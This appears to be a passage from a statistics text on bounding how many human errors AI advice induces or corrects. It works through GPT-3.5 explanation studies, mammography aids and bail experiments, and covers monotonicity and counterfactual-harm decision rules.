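People who are right with or without AI advice count towards both h0 and a0, so they cancel out of the subtraction, and H is the share of induced errors minus the share of corrected errors. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, give the same argument for medical treatments. They add that people commonly misunderstand the point, and that even a perfect randomized trial cannot show how many patients benefited without strong, untestable assumptions.

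### The fewest and the most errors the advice could have caused

The averages do set limits. Induced errors minus corrected errors equals H, and corrected errors cannot be negative, so the share of induced errors is at least H. It cannot exceed h0, because only people who would have been right can lose a right answer. Nor can it exceed 1 − a0, because every induced error is a wrong answer in the aided arm. Therefore

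max(0, h0 − a0) ≤ induced errors ≤ min(h0, 1 − a0).

For GPT-3.5's wrong explanations, this gives 14% to 49%, the figures in the two tables. The same reasoning for corrected errors on AI-correct items gives

max(0, a1 − h1) ≤ corrected errors ≤ min(1 − h1, a1),

or 26% to 39%, since accuracy there rose from 61% to 87%. At the upper limit, right explanations would also have caused 13 induced errors per hundred answers. Weighting the two kinds of claim by how common they were, the explanations caused between 3 and 21 errors per hundred claims and corrected between 20 and 38. The difference is 17 wherever the truth lies.

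The limits are close together when people without AI are nearly always right. In Skitka's flight simulator, students without the aid missed only 3% of the unannounced events, so the aid could have corrected very few misses. It caused misses on 38% to 41% of those events.

These limits are estimates. The confidence interval for H in the GPT-3.5 study includes zero, so the true lower limit could be zero. Recruiting more people would make both limits more precise but would not make them converge.

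Gabriel and colleagues also deal with outcomes with more than two levels. In Study 2 by Marcoccia and colleagues, where the AI was nearly always wrong, 44.9% of unaided answers were right or "I don't know", compared with 11.4% of answers from people who could consult the AI. If declining to answer is better than being wrong, access to the AI made between 33.5% and 44.9% of the answers worse.

### How background information narrows the limits

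Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that limits of this kind are the narrowest possible given only the averages. Researchers can narrow them further by using information about people or items to form groups, calculating the limits for each group, and averaging the results weighted by group size.

Separating the claims the AI got right from those it got wrong narrows the range of errors its explanations could have caused. In the GPT-3.5 study, overall accuracy was about 58% without explanations and 76% with them, which implies only that the explanations caused between 0 and 24 errors per hundred claims. Separating the claims narrows the range to between 3 and 21. The lower limit rises above zero because gains on the claims the AI got right no longer offset losses on those it got wrong.

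Knowing something about the people can help in the same way. Here is an invented example for AI-wrong items, with two equally large groups whose combined averages are again 49% and 35%:

| People's knowledge of the topic | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | Induced errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 20% | 26% | 0% to 20% |
| Extensive | 78% | 44% | 34% to 56% |
| Both groups | 49% | 35% | 17% to 38% |

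Kallus applied the method to an experiment on help for unemployed people in France. Moving everyone from private to public job counselling would have slightly increased the share who found work within six months. Without background information, the results were consistent with the change harming nobody. When Kallus took account of characteristics recorded before the programme, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, and so did its confidence interval. Some people would therefore have found work with private counselling but not with public counselling.

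The characteristics did not predict employment very well, so the limits stayed far apart. Kallus also points out that the calculation does not identify the people who would be harmed. One could start by looking at groups for whom the average effect is negative, but some people in those groups may still benefit.

### Assuming that advice only attracts

Monotonicity is the assumption that advice never moves anyone away from the answer it recommends. If it holds, correct advice cannot cause errors, so corrected errors on AI-correct items equal B, or 26 per hundred answers in the GPT-3.5 study. On AI-wrong items with two options, going from wrong to right would mean moving away from the AI's answer, which the assumption rules out. Induced errors on those items therefore equal H, or 14 per hundred answers.

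With more than two options, monotonicity (the assumption that advice never moves anyone away from the recommended answer) is too weak to determine how many errors the advice caused on AI-wrong items. Suppose the right answer is A, and the AI recommends C but explains convincingly why B is impossible. Someone who would have chosen B may now choose A. Monotonicity allows this change because the person has not moved away from C. In the multiple-choice example used earlier, the share choosing the right answer fell from 40% to 30% and the share choosing the AI's answer rose from 15% to 45%. With or without monotonicity, the advice could have caused anywhere from 10 to 40 errors per hundred answers. Under the stricter assumption that advice either leaves an answer alone or moves it to the recommended option, it caused exactly 10.

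Monotonicity can fail in several ways even with two options. Someone inclined to call a false claim true may read the AI's muddled argument for it, notice the contradiction and decide that the claim is false, in which case wrong advice has corrected an error. Something like this may have happened in the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where adding ChatGPT-5's explanations to its wrong answers raised accuracy. Distrust can have a similar effect. Someone who has just watched an assistant fail four times may abandon a right answer because the assistant agrees with it, which is an induced error on an AI-correct item.

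When an AI shows evidence without a verdict, there is no recommended answer for readers to move towards or away from. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, one group saw quotations but not the AI's conclusion. Even if we treat the hidden conclusion as the recommendation, a good quotation may lead a reader to the opposite view, so there is little reason to assume monotonicity for this kind of display.

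Monotonicity, the assumption that advice never pushes anyone away from the answer it recommends, cannot be checked for each person, but it can be tested against averages. If it holds, advice cannot lower average accuracy on items the AI gets right or, when there are only two options, raise it on items the AI gets wrong. Clear evidence of either effect would refute the assumption. Jain and colleagues found a 2.5-point gain on sentences the AI got wrong, but that could easily be due to chance. Finding neither effect supports monotonicity only weakly, because a few people can move away from the advised answer while the average moves toward it.

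Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, draw a similar distinction between a condition on individuals and a condition on averages. They studied systems that show people a short list of possible labels for an image and require them to choose from it. Under both conditions, a shorter list is never harder to use, as long as it includes the right label. If this is true of every individual, the system causes an error exactly when someone would have been right alone and the list omits the right label. If it is true only on average, one can calculate only upper and lower limits on how often the system causes errors, and the researchers found that these were often far apart.

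When a system limits which labels people can choose, some of the harm is certain under either condition, because a person who knows the right label cannot choose it if it is missing. People can reject ordinary advice, so researchers cannot use this reasoning to identify the errors it causes. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) confirms that researchers cannot tell from people's answers how often individuals violate the condition.

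### People who would not give the same answer twice

So far, we have treated each person's unaided answer as fixed but unobserved. But someone who is unsure about a claim may call it true in the morning and false in the afternoon, so they have only some probability of being right without the AI.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) illustrates the difference with two dangers that kill equally often. Suppose an antidote to a snakebite fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain genetic condition. It would fail in the same people every time. A revolver with a bullet in one of its six chambers also kills one player in six, but if everyone spun the cylinder again, different people would die. The death rate alone does not distinguish the two dangers.

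Suppose that everyone in the GPT-3.5 study had a 49% chance of correctly judging a claim the AI got wrong when working alone, and a 35% chance when shown the AI's explanation. The explanations would then make everyone 14 percentage points less likely to be right. If each person judged the same claim once in each condition, and the two answers were independent, the person would be right without the AI and wrong with it in 32% of cases (0.49 × 0.65). In another 18% (0.51 × 0.35), the person would be wrong without the AI and right with it. Someone who counted those 18% might conclude that the wrong explanations had corrected these errors, although they made nobody more likely to be right.

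Even advice with no effect would seem to cause 25 errors and correct 25. Collecting two answers from each person therefore does not show which errors the advice caused or corrected. A group that answers twice without AI would show how often people change their answers anyway, but not which changes in the group with AI would have happened without the advice.

B and H keep their meaning in either case, because they are differences between averages. One can also restate monotonicity as the condition that advice never makes anyone less likely to give the recommended answer. In the example, H is then the average loss in people's chance of being right, and interpreting it doesn't require asking what anyone would have answered on a particular occasion.

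### Whether individual harm should guide decisions

Knowing the total number of induced errors matters most to someone who thinks causing an error is worse than failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) express the medical principle "do no harm" this way in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*. Under their rule, killing a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved a life.

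Suppose an organization considers each error that AI advice causes twice as bad as a corrected error is good. In the GPT-3.5 study, per hundred claims, the explanations caused between 3 and 21 errors and corrected 17 more than they caused. Counting the caused errors twice makes the explanations' value 17 minus the number caused, which is between −4 and 14. The organization therefore cannot decide from this study whether to use them. The break-even formula that multiplied H by a factor c avoided this difficulty by weighting only the net harm, but it gives the right answer here only if monotonicity holds.

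Koch and Imai (2025) proved in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that this problem is general. If a rule for ranking options considers what would have happened under the options not chosen, an experiment can always determine the ranking only if the rule scores each option's outcome separately and adds the scores. A rule with a special penalty for "right alone but wrong with AI" does not meet this condition. When there are only two options, every rule that meets it gives the same ranking as some ordinary rule that ignores what might have happened. Counting individual harm when choosing between AI and no AI therefore either leaves the ranking unchanged or requires information that the experiment cannot provide.

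Some statisticians reject the whole approach. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" and argue that only the outcome that actually happens should count. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, rules of this kind will generally lead to more deaths than rules based on average outcomes.

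Gelman and Mikhaeil give the example of a player who must face a revolver with a one-in-six chance of death but may switch to one with a one-in-seven chance. If the two guns are independent, switching has a 6/42 chance of saving a player the old gun would have killed and a 5/42 chance of killing a player the old gun would have spared. Under a rule that counts deaths caused as twice as important as deaths prevented, the player should keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this result by treating survival as a probability, so that switching raises every player's chance of survival and harms nobody. But if the choice were between two antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions, switching would kill particular people who would otherwise have lived, and it could be reasonable to follow the rule and not switch.

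In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the rule by applying the same numbers to bail. Suppose 83% of defendants would avoid a new arrest if released and 86% would if the judge demanded cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who is reluctant to cause harm through coercion might reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over what would happen under every option. But this shows only that the preferences are consistent, and a judge who holds them still cannot observe how many defendants bail would help and how many it would harm.

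When there are more than two options, choosing the less harmful one in each pair can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud's *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) describes three imaginary responses to tuberculosis with six possible outcomes. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, but at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Koch and colleagues respond that the circle disappears if one evaluates all the options together instead of in pairs. The circle cannot arise when answers are either right or wrong and gains and losses count equally, because the share of people helped minus the share harmed then equals the difference in accuracy.

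For most decisions about AI advice, average accuracy is the better starting point. Patients who cannot know whether the AI would help or mislead their own doctor have good reason to want the lowest overall chance of a wrong diagnosis. An organization that gives extra weight to errors the AI causes should calculate its decision at both limits and report any conflict between the results. The bail experiment by Ben-Michael and colleagues did not need these assumptions to compare how often the judge made the wrong decision with and without the recommendation. It found no significant difference.

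### Groups defined before the experiment

Researchers can estimate B and H for any group they define before random assignment. They might group people by experience or by scores on practice items, and group items by how many people got them wrong in a pilot study. Each group then has its own aided and unaided arms. Groups based on what people did with the advice, such as those who adopted it and those who rejected it, have no unaided arm for comparison.

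It can be useful to group people by their own preferences. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl argue that data on patients who chose their own treatment can reveal individual harm that a trial alone would miss. In one of their invented examples, a drug reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points in a trial. After adding data on men who decided for themselves, they conclude that the drug would kill 21% of men. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) found the same harm using only average effects within groups. The drug reduces deaths by 70 points among men who would have chosen it and increases them by 70 points among those who would not. They also proved that whenever data of this kind reveal harm to individuals, the data show a harmful average effect in at least one group. In an experiment on AI advice,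 researchers could ask everyone before assignment whether they would want to consult the AI on each item, then estimate its effect separately by answer.

Dividing people into groups can reveal effects that an overall average hides, but it also makes chance findings more likely. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the British trial that had found no significant average effect of older mammography software. The trial's 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the computer, in random order.

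Povyakalo and colleagues assumed that each reader had some probability of recalling each cancer, and modelled how the computer changed that probability. They rated a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the computer. They rated each reader by the share of cancers recalled without the computer minus the share of healthy women recalled.

| Readers | Cancers | Change in the probability of recall with the computer | 95% interval |
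|---|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers | 45 easier cancers | +0.016 | 0.003 to 0.028 |
| 6 strongest readers | 15 harder cancers | −0.145 | −0.257 to −0.034 |

The researchers attribute the lack of an average effect to gains and losses that cancelled out, but the results in these two groups do not fully explain it. The gain was about 32 extra recalls in 1,980 readings and the loss was about 13 fewer recalls in 90, which leaves a small net gain. The overall effect may have been insignificant mainly because the computer helped so little.

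Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. They chose the cutoff between stronger and weaker readers after seeing which readers the computer seemed to help and which it seemed to hinder. The confidence intervals do not account for that choice, so they are probably too narrow.

Regression to the mean may also explain part of the drop among the six strongest readers. The researchers selected them partly for doing well in the same unaided session that served as the baseline. If some of them had been lucky in that session, they would tend to do worse in the other one even if the computer had no effect. Without the computer, these six recalled 40% of the harder cancers and the other readers 29%. If the six were really no better than the others on these cancers, about 11 of the 14.5 points they lost would be due to luck.

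Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because a reader's rating was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they recalled. The p-value was 0.08, however, so this is only weak reassurance. Judging difficulty from the unaided readings would tend to make the computer look better on the harder cancers, so the two biases partly offset each other.

The finding that computer aid may harm the best readers justifies another experiment, but not taking the computer away from them. A new experiment should rate the readers on separate mammograms and fix the dividing line between stronger and weaker readers in advance. It should also include healthy women in the analysis, because if the strongest readers became more reluctant to recall anyone, fewer false alarms might make up for some of the missed cancers.

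### What a study can say about one person or one error

We can use a group's average to predict the result for a similar person. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by an average of 14 points among trainee doctors, then 14 points is a reasonable prediction for a trainee about whom we know nothing else. But some trainees may lose nothing, so the average does not measure how easily that particular trainee is misled.

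Researchers can measure the average effect on one person by randomizing that person's cases, as in the Dane County experiment. The rise of 5.6 percentage points in the judge's agreement with the recommendation had a standard error of 2.0 points over nearly 1,900 hearings. This result is about one person, but it is still an average over hearings. The recommendation could have brought the judge into agreement at anywhere from 5.6% to 30% of hearings, and nobody can tell which ones.

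Few people judge enough cases to give a precise estimate of their own H. If a doctor judged 100 cases in which the AI was wrong, half of them with its advice, the standard error of that doctor's H would be about 10 percentage points. Advice on earlier cases could also influence the doctor's judgments on the unaided ones.

Suppose we pick a wrong answer at random from the aided arm's answers to AI-wrong items. The probability that the AI caused this error lies between the two limits on induced errors, each divided by 1 − a0, the share of the arm's answers to these items that are wrong. In the table, we treat the groups as comparable and ignore chance error.

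| Errors made with the AI | Error rate | Probability that the AI caused a given error |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed in the flight simulator | 41% | 93% to 100% |
| Unmarked cancers missed in the study by Alberdi and colleagues | 79% | 32% to 58% |
| Claims misjudged after a wrong GPT-3.5 explanation | 65% | 22% to 75% |

In the simulator, the aid very probably caused any particular miss. For a missed cancer, we cannot say whether the software was more likely than not to be responsible. If monotonicity holds, the probability that GPT-3.5 caused a given error is exactly 22%, which matches the earlier estimate that nearly four fifths of those errors would have happened anyway. Without monotonicity, as few as 25% of them might have happened anyway.

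Si and colleagues' estimated accuracies therefore imply that wrong explanations caused at least 14 errors per hundred answers, but they don't show that any particular participant would have been right without GPT-3.5, even one who followed its advice word for word.
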